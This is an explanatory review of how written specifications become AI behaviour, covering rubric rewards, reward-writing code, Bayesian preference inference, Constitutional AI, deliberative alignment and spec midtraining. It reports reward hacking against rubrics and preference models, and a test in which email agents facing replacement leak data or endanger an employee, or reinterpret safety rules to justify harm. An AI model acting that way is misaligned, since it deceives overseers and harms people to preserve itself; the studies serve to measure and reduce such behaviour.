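A learner can score well on a rubric without giving better answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces this to two causes, one of which is a weak judge that gives credit for criteria an answer doesn't meet. When GPT-4o-mini judged answers in medical training, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of newly earned credits early on and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

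The other cause is the rubric itself, and a stronger judge didn't remove it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. A panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but on a seven-point scale they scored 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

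About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to checking for errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways an answer could go wrong. This imbalance probably explains the result, but the evidence is correlational, and the researchers trained each configuration only once.

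*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested one cause by keeping the criteria the same and changing how they were combined. When the reward was a weighted sum of the criteria, training a small model on medical questions raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on separate criteria written by physicians from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in text.

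The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training by editing the original model's answers and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a concrete medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

They then grouped the criteria without changing their wording, so that each group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. A fuller version, which also gave no credit for a group if the answer had specific failures such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. A language model did the grading, not clinicians. The damage also doesn't occur in every domain, since judges without a rubric preferred the trained models in writing and dialogue.

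*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that choosing the weights and choosing how to combine the scores are separate decisions. Both are claims about what the text's author wants. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, which assumes that nothing else can make up for the failure. That seems right for an emergency referral. For the shop, treating the deadline as essential would mean that no amount of customer loyalty could excuse a return one day late.

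Other remedies change the rubric or how training uses it. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defective rubrics before training. It reports that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at every step, so that the list the learner optimises for keeps changing. Leaving out criteria makes the rubric harder to exploit, but it can't add a preference missing from it.

### Writing the reward as code

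Instead of judging each piece of behaviour, a language model can write a program that does so. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write rewards for simulated robots:

1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the simulator's source code, which shows the variables a reward can use.
2. It writes 16 candidate reward functions.
3. A reinforcement learner trains on each candidate that runs, and a separate task score, F, rates the resulting behaviour.
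4. GPT-4 receives the best candidate and a record of how each part of its reward changed during training, then writes 16 revised versions.
5. After five rounds, the system keeps the reward that led to the highest F.

One of the rewards, for turning an object in a robot's hand, ended with this line (slightly abbreviated):

`0.5 * rotation_reward + 0.3 * distance_reward - 0.2 * velocity_penalty`

GPT-4 chose all three weights. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. On one set of tasks, average performance fell by 28.6% when GPT-4 saw only the task metric F instead of the full record of training.

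However, the benchmarks' designers had already defined success by supplying F, so the weights only had to help the robot learn to score well on it. An owner who could write an equivalent of F for the shop would leave few preferences unstated.

Ma and colleagues also tried teaching a simulated humanoid to run by replacing the automatic training record with a person's written comments. The comments asked for a safer, more stable gait, a hidden preference that came out only when somebody watched the result. Of 20 people who compared videos, a large majority preferred the resulting runner, even though it was slightly slower than the one trained with the original best reward.

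Later systems mostly change the feedback that the code-writing model receives. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CARD, a 2025 method that uses recorded behaviour to refine reward code without retraining the learner for every revision. *MLREF* (2026) builds rewards from reusable modules. *EvoNav* (2026), a robot navigation system, starts from a reward derived from earlier human work and gives the model several performance measures instead of one.

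*RDA* (2026) comes closer to what the shop would need. It splits the instruction into subtasks, then uses a model to review the trained behaviour and explain what went wrong, for example that a humanoid walked near a package but didn't get behind it. It uses these explanations to revise the subtasks and the code. Because *RDA* relies on a model's interpretation of the instruction, it has some of the same weaknesses as direct scoring.

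The work required is another obstacle. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier reward-writing methods for often needing human feedback or extensive search. The shop would also have to simulate its customers, including how angry they get when it refuses a refund, and the clause doesn't specify that either.

### Treating the text as evidence

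Each method above produces a single scoring procedure, which the learner treats as correct. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants. In the paper's example, a designer expects a robot to meet only grass and dirt, and writes a reward that doesn't mention lava. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in every case the designer considered, so the robot should conclude that it doesn't know how the designer feels about lava.

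Their model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind. If w is the true reward, w̃ the written one and M that environment, then

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β × the true reward that a robot following w̃ would earn in M, on average)

A larger β means a more reliable designer. The same reasoning works for a sentence. Let θ be a candidate for the author's true reward and u the words that the author wrote. Bayes' rule gives

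P(θ | u) = P(u | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(u | θ′) P(θ′)

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Suppose the shop owner might care only about cost, only about goodwill, or about both equally, and these start out equally likely. An owner who cares only about cost could still write "Be generous with loyal customers", perhaps because other shops do, but is less likely to.

| Candidate | Prior | Chance of writing the sentence | Posterior |
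|---|---|---|---|
| Cost only | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Goodwill only | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Balanced | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

For the first row, the calculation is (0.1 × 1/3) / (0.9 × 1/3) = 0.11. The chances in the third column are invented, but a language model can estimate such numbers. *Language and Experience* (2025) uses a Llama model to estimate how likely a speaker would be to give a piece of advice under each hypothesis about how a game works. The model doesn't accurately imitate human speakers, but only the ratios between the chances matter. Chances of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.03 would give the owner the same posteriors.

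### Using the whole posterior

The software now has to decide what to do about the ten-year customer's opened toaster. The next table gives each action a score from 0 to 10 under each candidate. The balanced score is the average of the other two, and the "posterior average" column weights the three scores by 0.11, 0.56 and 0.33.

| Action | Cost only | Goodwill only | Balanced | Posterior average | Worst score |
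|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund plus £40 voucher | 0 | 10 | 5 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Full refund | 5 | 9 | 7 | **7.9** | 5 |
| 60% refund | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.3 | **6** |
| Refuse | 10 | 0 | 5 | 2.8 | 0 |

If the software acts on the most likely candidate, which counts only goodwill, it adds the voucher. This spends another £40 for one extra point of goodwill and ignores a 44% chance that the owner cares about the money. If it maximises the average score under the posterior, it gives a plain refund. If it chooses the action whose worst score is highest, it refunds 60%.

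Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the expected reward is the same as treating the average weights (here 0.28 for cost and 0.72 for goodwill) as certain. They wanted their robot to avoid anything it was unsure about, which averaging does not make it do, so they used the worst-case reward instead. In simulations with lava that the designer had forgotten, robots that used the worst case entered the lava less often than robots that optimised the written reward as given. All the methods did worse when the designer had defined the reward using a classifier that had not been trained on lava and could mistake it for the target.

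Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that plans for the worst case will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava. The worst-case choice can also depend on which action is scored as zero. If we score every action relative to refusing, refusal gets 0 under all three candidates, while the other actions get −10, −5 and −3 under "cost only". The worst-case rule now selects refusal, although the owner's preferences haven't changed. The posterior average still favours the full refund.

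### Inferring preferences from flight requests

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, tested this approach on real sentences. If somebody asks for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also the most expensive, the choice of flight suggests that they might like JetBlue or might like paying more. The wording makes JetBlue the better guess. Their model of the speaker combines these two sources:

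P(u | θ) = α × P_action(u | θ) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ)

The first term is the chance of using the words to pick out the best flight on offer, and the second is the chance of using them to describe the preferences themselves. The researchers set α to 0.5.

Online workers played a booking game in pairs. One player, the "user", saw a list of eight weights on features such as airline, price and number of stops, which was hidden from the other player. In the first round both players saw three flights, and the user described the one they wanted. Each later round brought three new flights, and the other player either guessed which one the user would want or asked for another description. Both earned more if the guess was correct and the other player hadn't asked for another description. The 813 games produced 2,568 messages.

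Lin and colleagues kept 91 games for testing. After each message, their model estimated the user's weights and used them to choose from 1,000 random sets of three flights:

| Evidence the model used | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
| Requested flight only | 52.8% |
| Description of preferences only | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

Guessing would be right about a third of the time. The wording clearly helps, but adding the requested flight to it gained only 1.3 points. A model given the exact values of three of the eight weights and no information about the others would score 60.2%. Lin and colleagues observed that even when users tried to describe everything they wanted, their trade-offs between features remained ambiguous. For example, one user asked for Delta "if affordable" without saying how much more Delta was worth.

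These conditions were also favourable because the 91 test games were those where the players had communicated best. The users were also reading their preferences off a screen, whereas a shop owner has to work out what they want before writing it down.

### Did the author have the relevant cases in mind?

Treating words as evidence requires a model of how the author chose them. The usual assumption is that the author had the relevant cases in mind and picked words to suit them. The flight-booking users nearly fit this assumption, since they could see the flights and earned points for being understood. The shop owner fits it less well, having written just two sentences to cover all the returns the shop would ever receive.

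The inference can go wrong if the reader is mistaken about which cases the author considered. The omission of courier damage is evidence that it needs no special treatment only if the owner considered it. The ship surveyors at DNV left out half of their working day because they didn't think it was relevant to software, so even an expert's silence can be poor evidence of indifference.

A reader can allow for this by supposing an even chance that the owner wrote "be generous" without thinking of anything like an opened toaster, and that in that case the owner had a 0.3 chance of writing the sentence, whatever their weights. The chances in the third column of the first table become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and the posteriors become 0.22, 0.44 and 0.33. The sentence is now weaker evidence that the owner cares only about goodwill. A full refund still has the best posterior average, but software that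 acts on the most likely candidate would still add the voucher.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) examined a stronger version of the assumption, that people choose their actions to *teach* the machine. They proved that if the person and the machine share the same goal, a machine that wrongly models the person as not teaching does at least as well as one that wrongly models the person as teaching. The proof assumes that the machine responds optimally to its model of the person, and that teaching helps a machine that doesn't model it.

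They then used data from 60 people who moved a character across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would see their route. A program tried to infer from each route which colours were safe, and it did better when it assumed that nobody was teaching. This was true even for the people who were trying to teach, though the difference in that group was not statistically significant. One reason may be that only 70% of those people fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of an ordinary player.

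The participants gave demonstrations, not written instructions, so the result may not apply to texts. It also doesn't support taking the refund clause literally, since the more successful program still used Bayes' rule to infer preferences. The danger is reading too much into how someone expressed themselves. For example, a reader might conclude from "promptly" that the owner considered and rejected a fixed deadline, when the owner had only written the first word that came to mind.

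## How does a language model acquire a policy from a written specification?

Few shop owners will put probabilities on their preferences. They are more likely to give the refund clause to a language model, either by training the model on it or by including it in the prompt whenever a customer asks for a refund.

Let u be the text, s the situation, a the action and θ the model's weights. Training on the text gives the policy

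π(a | s) = p(a | s; θ′), where θ′ = Train(θ, D(u))

and showing the text gives

π(a | s) = p(a | s, u; θ)

Here D(u) is training data written from the text, usually by another language model, so the trained model learns the writer's interpretation of "promptly". If the shop gives the model the clause instead, the owner can change the policy by editing a sentence.

Commercial chatbots often combine training and prompting. The developer trains its own specification into the weights, and a business that uses the model adds its policy in the prompt.

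### Constitutional AI

In 2022, developers mostly made chatbots safer by paying people to compare pairs of answers. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Constitutional AI* (2022), replaced the human judgments about harm with a model's judgments, which relied on a short list of written principles. The method has four steps:

1. **Critique.** A model answers a prompt that tries to elicit something harmful. It then receives one principle, drawn at random, and criticises its own answer in the light of it.
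2. **Revision.** The model rewrites the answer to deal with the criticism. After several rounds, the researchers train a model on the revised answers.
3. **Preference judgment.** The newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt. A judge model reads both, along with one randomly drawn principle, and estimates the probability that each is the better one.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** A preference model learns to predict these judgments, together with human judgments of helpfulness. The chatbot then trains to score highly with the preference model.

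Nothing in these steps tells the judge how to weigh one principle against another. Suppose the shop's list has one principle about good condition and one about generosity to loyal customers. For the ten-year customer's opened toaster, the judge prefers a refund with probability 0.1 under the principle about condition and 0.8 under the one about generosity. If each comes up half the time, the average is 0.45. A standard preference model turns this into a difference in scores of

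r(refund) − r(refuse) = ln(0.45 / 0.55) ≈ −0.20

so training pushes the chatbot towards refusing. If the owner adds another sentence about generosity and the judge treats it the same way, the average becomes (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.57, and training now favours the refund. The numbers are invented, but they show that repeating a principle can change the policy, even if the owner only meant to make it clearer.

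The chatbot can also exploit the preference model, much as other learners exploit a rubric. Bai and colleagues found that a chatbot trained for too long included stock reassurances, such as telling people they were valued, in most of its answers to harmful prompts.

### Deliberative alignment

The training examples in constitutional AI don't include the principles, so the chatbot has to learn them from revised answers and scores. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI taught the text of a specification more directly to models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

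OpenAI researchers gave a reasoning model prompts along with the relevant parts of the company's safety specification, and the model wrote reasoning that referred to the specification, followed by an answer. A judge model that also had the specification filtered out poor examples. The researchers then removed the specification from the remaining examples and trained the model on them, which taught it to recall the relevant policy without seeing it. During later reinforcement learning, a judge with the specification scored the answers but not the reasoning, to avoid rewarding reasoning that merely looked good.

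This combines the two routes, because the model reasons about each case but from memory. If the shop changed its deadline from 14 days to 30, someone would have to retrain the model. *SpecAlign* (2026) addresses this problem by generating training data directly from a specification, so a developer can adapt an existing model whenever the document changes.

### The cheese experiment

Both methods rely on examples of good behaviour, and examples can be as ambiguous as written specifications. If every customer who gets a late refund in the training data is both loyal and a big spender, the model could learn to reward either loyalty or spending. Both policies fit all the examples, but only the one that rewards loyalty would give a late refund to a ten-year customer who buys one kettle a year.

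*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tries to settle this by explaining the examples before the model sees them. It adds a stage between pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of general text, and fine-tuning, when it learns from conversations that show the desired behaviour. In the added stage, the model reads many synthetic documents that discuss its specification and the reasons behind it.

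Their simplest experiment used conversations in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone with these preferences might value affordable things, value American things, or just like cream cheese. The researchers wrote two specifications, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by a liking for America. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, each on documents about one specification, and then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

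The two models generalised differently. The affordability model preferred cheaper and more accessible things in areas the training conversations did not cover, including art, transport and fashion. The America model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the intended values less strongly.

A written reason can determine which of several policies a model learns from the same behaviour. If the shop's past refunds fit more than one policy, a sentence such as "we make exceptions for long-standing customers because they recommend us to their friends" could settle which one the model learns. This helps only if the owner writes the reason down, and the cheese experiment doesn't show what happens when the specification also leaves the choice open.

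The effect is also uneven. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could with six models. They pointed out that documents praising American things might make a model more pro-American by themselves, without changing what it learns from the cheese conversations. To separate the two effects, they measured how strongly each model showed the trait T with and without midtraining (M) and the cheese conversations (C), and calculated

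[T(M, C) − T(no M, C)] − [T(M, no C) − T(no M, no C)]

A positive result means that midtraining has more effect when the cheese conversations follow it. Of 12 combinations of model and value, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had the largest effect for America (0.160) and Mistral-Nemo the largest for affordability (0.199), but neither had a clear effect for the other value. Baines and colleagues used a single training run in each case and had to reconstruct some of the original materials.

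### From cheese to harmful agents

Li and colleagues also tested whether midtraining makes agents safer. In their test, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this through harmful acts such as leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning conversations contained nothing like this, since each was a single question and answer. The specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why an agent with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also borrowed Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

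The table shows how often the agents did something harmful.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Baseline based on deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The baseline reproduces the supervised stage of deliberative alignment but not the reinforcement learning, so these figures aren't a comparison of midtraining with OpenAI's full method. Baines and colleagues tested the released models and got similar results, with harmful behaviour in 3.3% and 10.7% of cases after midtraining and fine-tuning.

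The baseline also improves with more data. Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With midtraining, Qwen3-32B matched the baseline using about a tenth as many examples, but with enough examples the baseline caught up and both came close to zero. At that point the test is too easy to show whether midtraining still has an advantage. They acknowledge that midtraining might not add much to extensive reasoning training.

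The agent tests in *Model Spec Midtraining* started from models that already had chat training, although the researchers would normally do midtraining before a model learns to act as an assistant. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, they explained that they wanted to see whether the method could improve production models.

### When the examples contradict the text

Baines and colleagues then tested what happens when a few demonstrations support the wrong policy. Their models acted as clerks in a fictional shipping network, choosing which crew should get each trading run. One set of midtraining documents described clerks who follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had fewer runs that year and never mentions cost. Another set described clerks who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. In all 8,192 demonstrations that followed, the crew selected under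 the charter was also the cheapest.

The researchers then tested GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on cases where the two motives disagreed. After reading about the charter, it followed the charter 90% of the time, and after reading about profit, it chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. These results agree with the cheese experiment. But when 164 of the demonstrations (2%) favoured the opposite motive, the rates fell to 13% and 46%.

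Only those 164 examples distinguished the two motives, so it is less strange than it sounds that 2% of the data caused the reversal. It is still a practical problem, because a shop that trains a model on 8,192 past refunds might easily include 164 where staff misapplied the policy. Asking the model about the policy would not reveal the damage, since the charter-trained model recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

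Midtraining offers some protection against reversed examples. When Baines and colleagues reversed 2% of the examples in the email-agent experiment, harmful behaviour in Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6% to 31% with midtraining and reached 65% without it. With 20% reversed, the midtrained model returned to roughly its original rate, at 67%. Qwen3-32B returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples were reversed.

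A model also often fails to follow rules that it reads about but never sees demonstrated. The charter had seven clauses, and in one experiment the demonstrations covered only five. Reading about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Compliance was lower still when the documents described these two clauses without a worked example. An owner who writes a rule about courier damage but includes no such cases in the training data can't count on the model to follow it.

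The effect of midtraining also depends on the training method that comes after it. In another model, midtraining increased charter-following by 34 points when followed by supervised demonstrations, but by about 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When allowed to reason, the model sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

An earlier experiment also found that such effects can fade. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained versions of a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens (word fragments) of stories and articles about AI systems behaving well or badly. After reasoning training, the good and bad versions performed about equally on realistic agent tests. The documents did not discuss a specification, so the result doesn't refute Li and colleagues, but it gives some reason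 to doubt that what a model learns in midtraining lasts through the heavy training that commercial models receive.

### Rules, reasons or more rules?

A specification's author can use extra space to explain the existing rules or to add more detailed ones. Li and colleagues compared these options using three specifications that shared the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second explained the values behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many subrules, in about as many words as the explanations. The models received equal amounts of training on each specification.

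Both longer versions reduced harmful behaviour by the email agents. They also reduced what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act:

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Reasons may help because a rule's wording alone can allow readings that favor what a model already tends to do, and a stated purpose rules out many of them. This applies Fuller's point about the truck in the park to a reader biased toward one interpretation. However, the evidence comes from two related models and one kind of danger, so it doesn't show that explanations would also work better for an ordinary matter like a refund deadline, where a number is easy to state and most people don't care about the reason for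 it.

### OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution

The two best-known model specifications take different approaches, though the difference is less simple than it was. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contained both rules that nobody can override in a conversation and defaults that users or developers can change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), since September 2025 the order of authority has run from root-level rules through system, developer and user instructions down to guidelines. If two instructions conflict, the model should normally follow the one with more authority.

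OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons for writing so much down. Outsiders can tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or intended, and argue for a different rule. Staff in different departments can work from the same text, and testers have a list of what to test. Explicit rules also help when a model can't see the user's wider situation.

OpenAI argues that even a very capable model needs more than a short instruction such as "be helpful and safe" for questions about ethics and values, because "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". It says such an instruction works where there is an objectively right answer, as in mathematics.

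Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does include. Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to understand its situation well enough to work out such rules for itself, and to act well in cases the rules didn't anticipate. An earlier constitution was a list of separate principles. Anthropic replaced it because it came to believe that models can generalise to new situations only if they understand why their developers want certain behaviour.

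The constitution also acknowledges that judgment is less predictable and transparent than a rule, and harder to evaluate. Anthropic therefore thinks clear rules make most sense where mistakes would be severe, where a model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model.

OpenAI updated its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and moved some way towards explaining the values in it. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the document is now organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, reducing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It keeps the hierarchy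 of instructions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the versions line by line and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

The October version gives more guidance than most specifications on how a model should handle unstated preferences. In an example Infobae describes, a model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets the person correct it. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed rules on style, reasoning that a user's feedback and context are better evidence of what that user likes. Users can ask for an answer from a particular point of view, but a model should not adopt one just because the user seems to want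 to hear it.

A rule-based refund policy might read "14 days, unopened, except for customers of five years or more". An explained one might read "We refund goods that we can resell as new, and we would rather lose the price of a toaster than a regular customer." A reader can tell from the explanation that a customer of ten years should get a refund on an opened toaster, even though it doesn't mention packaging, because it states a trade-off that the rule leaves out. But a customer who wants to know whether day 20 is too late would get a clearer answer from the rule.

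Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Claude uses the constitution to write training data for later versions of itself, including documents about the constitution, relevant conversations, suitable responses and rankings of responses. Later models are therefore trained partly on an earlier model's interpretation of the text. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect its specification, partly because a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. The cheese experiment isolates this problem. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how closely models comply with the specification.

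### Reasoning from a policy at the moment of decision

The alternative to training is to give the model the policy and have it reason through it. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, studied when this reasoning is worthwhile. Their model, a Korean business assistant with 27 billion parameters, reads a policy, a list of software tools, notes on the current session and a customer's request. It then chooses one of seven actions: answer, ask for a missing fact, ask for confirmation, call one tool, call several tools, pass the case to a person, or refuse.

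On 2,800 cases of the kind it had trained on, the model chose the right action 93.5% of the time when it reasoned first and wrote its choice in a structured format, and 94.1% of the time when it skipped the reasoning and gave its choice as a single token. Han and colleagues detected no benefit from reasoning on familiar policies, though they didn't test whether the two methods were equally accurate. The median decision took 85 milliseconds without reasoning and 8.9 seconds with it. When the researchers restarted the same model, it changed 0.29% of its quick decisions and 3.00% of its reasoned ones.

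To test unfamiliar policies, Han and colleagues needed new cases with reliable correct answers, and their first attempt to get them failed. They took real statutes and company policies, added tools and principles, and had two commercial models independently label the right action in each case. The models agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.47 on one set of cases and 0.40 on another (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Of the 348 cases intended to test the boundary between answering from the policy and looking something up with a tool, the labelling models chose to call a tool in 3 and to answer in 182. The researchers concluded that this boundary had existed "in our heads and in our selection criteria", but not in the text.

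Their second attempt started from the answers:

1. They described each case by a set of hidden factors, such as whether a required fact is missing, whether an action needs the customer's confirmation, and whether the policy prohibits the request.
2. A program, which served as the hidden policy, checked its rules in a fixed order. The first rule that applied gave the correct action, and the program recorded which rule it was. The researchers kept only combinations of factors that led to exactly one action.
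3. Language models turned the factors into a written policy and request, without seeing the correct action.
4. Two other models read the result and tried to recover the factors. If they got a relevant factor wrong, the researchers rejected the case.
5. Another model looked for a different reading that would make some other action correct. If it found a convincing one, the researchers rejected that case too.

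In one case, a customer asks about the status of a life-insurance claim. The session notes don't give the status, so the model should look it up. A second case is identical except for one line that gives the status as under document review, so the model should answer without looking it up.

On 300 of these cases, reasoning made a large difference:

| | Written-out choice | Single token |
|---|---|---|
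| Without reasoning | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| With reasoning | 85.3% | 88.0% |

With a single-token choice, reasoning added 17.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12.3 to 23.0). The gain was larger on pairs of twin cases, where the model got both right 36.7% of the time without reasoning and 80.0% with it. So without reasoning, the model often missed the one fact that should have changed its decision. When other models rewrote the cases, reasoning added 21.8 points.

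These policies were invented, and all the results come from one fairly small model. Steps 2 and 5 were meant to exclude cases with more than one defensible action, so the method also removed much of the difficulty that the refund clause presents. The 17.3 points show that reasoning helps a model apply an unfamiliar policy that determines the answer, but not that it helps a model work out what an author wanted when the policy leaves the answer open.

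### Can training replace the reasoning?

Perhaps the model needed to reason only because nobody had taught it the relevant distinctions. Han and colleagues tested this by adding pairs of training examples that differed in one important factor. The pairs covered three distinctions: whether to answer or call a tool, whether to call a tool or ask for confirmation first, and whether information is missing. A control group of models received the same amount of randomly chosen business data. Neither group received extra examples about when to refuse a request and when to pass it to a person.

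Without reasoning, accuracy on the new cases changed as follows, relative to the control group:

| Boundary | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer or call a tool | +17.5 | 6.3 to 29.4 |
| Call a tool or ask for confirmation | +20.0 | 5.7 to 34.3 |
| Missing information | +2.2 | −2.2 to 7.8 |
| Refuse or pass to a person (no added examples) | +4.4 | −3.7 to 12.6 |

Training clearly helped with two of the three boundaries it covered, and the control group was already doing well on the third. The researchers detected no transfer to the boundary that training didn't cover. They tested only 45 cases there, so they can't rule out a modest gain, but the result fits Baines and colleagues' finding that models don't reliably follow clauses that weren't demonstrated to them. Some of the improvement may have come from a general habit of calling tools, since tool calls made up 37.8%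 of the added examples and only 11.1% of the control data.

When both groups could reason, the special training no longer helped. The specially trained models scored 86.9% overall and the control group 88.7%. Targeted examples are therefore most useful to a business that needs instant answers and knows in advance which distinctions matter.

One compromise is to use reasoning only when the model's confidence is low. Han and colleagues tried this and got 85.7% accuracy while using reasoning on half of the cases. It didn't reduce the use of reasoning further because the model was often confident and wrong when the policy was new. If the shop's owner adds a rule about courier damage, the model's confidence will be a poor guide to which returns need reasoning.

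## When and how should a system ask what the author wants?

The shop's software can't determine by reasoning alone whether the owner would accept an unopened kettle on day 20, because the clause leaves that open. The owner could answer in one sentence. But if the owner had to answer a question about every return, the software would save little work, so it needs a way to decide which questions are worth asking.

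### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much the answer to a question improves the expected result of the decision that follows it. If a question has possible answers y, and U(a) is the value of action a to the owner, the question is worth

VoI = Σ P(y) × maxₐ E[U(a) | y] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

The first term is the expected result if the software receives the answer and then picks the best action. The second is the expected result if it acts now.

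Suppose "promptly" means 14 days with probability 0.6 and 30 days with probability 0.4. The numbers below combine money and goodwill.

| Choice on day 20 | If the limit is 14 days (0.6) | If the limit is 30 days (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | −30 | +10 | −14 |
| Refuse | 0 | −20 | −8 |
| Ask, then act | 0 | +10 | 4 |

If the software doesn't ask, it should refuse, which is worth −8. If it asks and the owner answers truthfully, it can refuse under the 14-day limit and refund under the 30-day one, which is worth 4 on average. The answer is therefore worth 4 − (−8) = 12, so the software should ask if the burden of interrupting the owner is less than 12.

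Either mistake in this example loses 30 compared with the right choice, so the answer is worth 30 times the probability that the unaided choice is wrong. If the software were 95% sure of the 14-day limit, the answer would be worth only 1.5. But if a mistake lost 3,000, the answer would be worth 150 at the same confidence. A rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" ignores this difference. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared such thresholds with a value-of-information rule on 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The value-of-information rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with gains of up to 1.36 points of utility where the penalty for asking was high.

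For a kettle returned on day 3, knowing the deadline wouldn't change the decision, because both possible deadlines allow the refund. Some systems would ask anyway because they choose questions by information gain, which measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty about what the user wants. Learning the deadline removes 0.97 bits of uncertainty whether the kettle comes back on day 3 or day 20. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses this measure to steer agents away from generic, safe questions. Information gain may help an agent choose a more specific question, but it doesn't account for whether the answer would change what the agent does.

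The value of a question also depends on who answers it and how often the answer is useful. A customer who wants a refund may say "30 days" whatever the owner meant, in which case the answer is useless. The owner's answer applies to every later return between days 15 and 30, so a question that costs the owner 20 is worth asking if the answer will be used for two kettles, but not for only one.

### Estimating the value with a language model

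Real software doesn't come with a table of readings and payoffs. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use language models to produce a rough one. Their method, REVOIR, works as follows:

1. A model writes several guesses about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. It proposes several actions and scores each one under every guess. The best weighted average is the value of acting now.
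3. It proposes several questions. For each, it draws a guess at random according to the weights, simulates how a user who wanted that would answer, updates the weights and picks the best action again.
4. It asks the best question only if the result, minus the cost of asking and answering, beats acting now.

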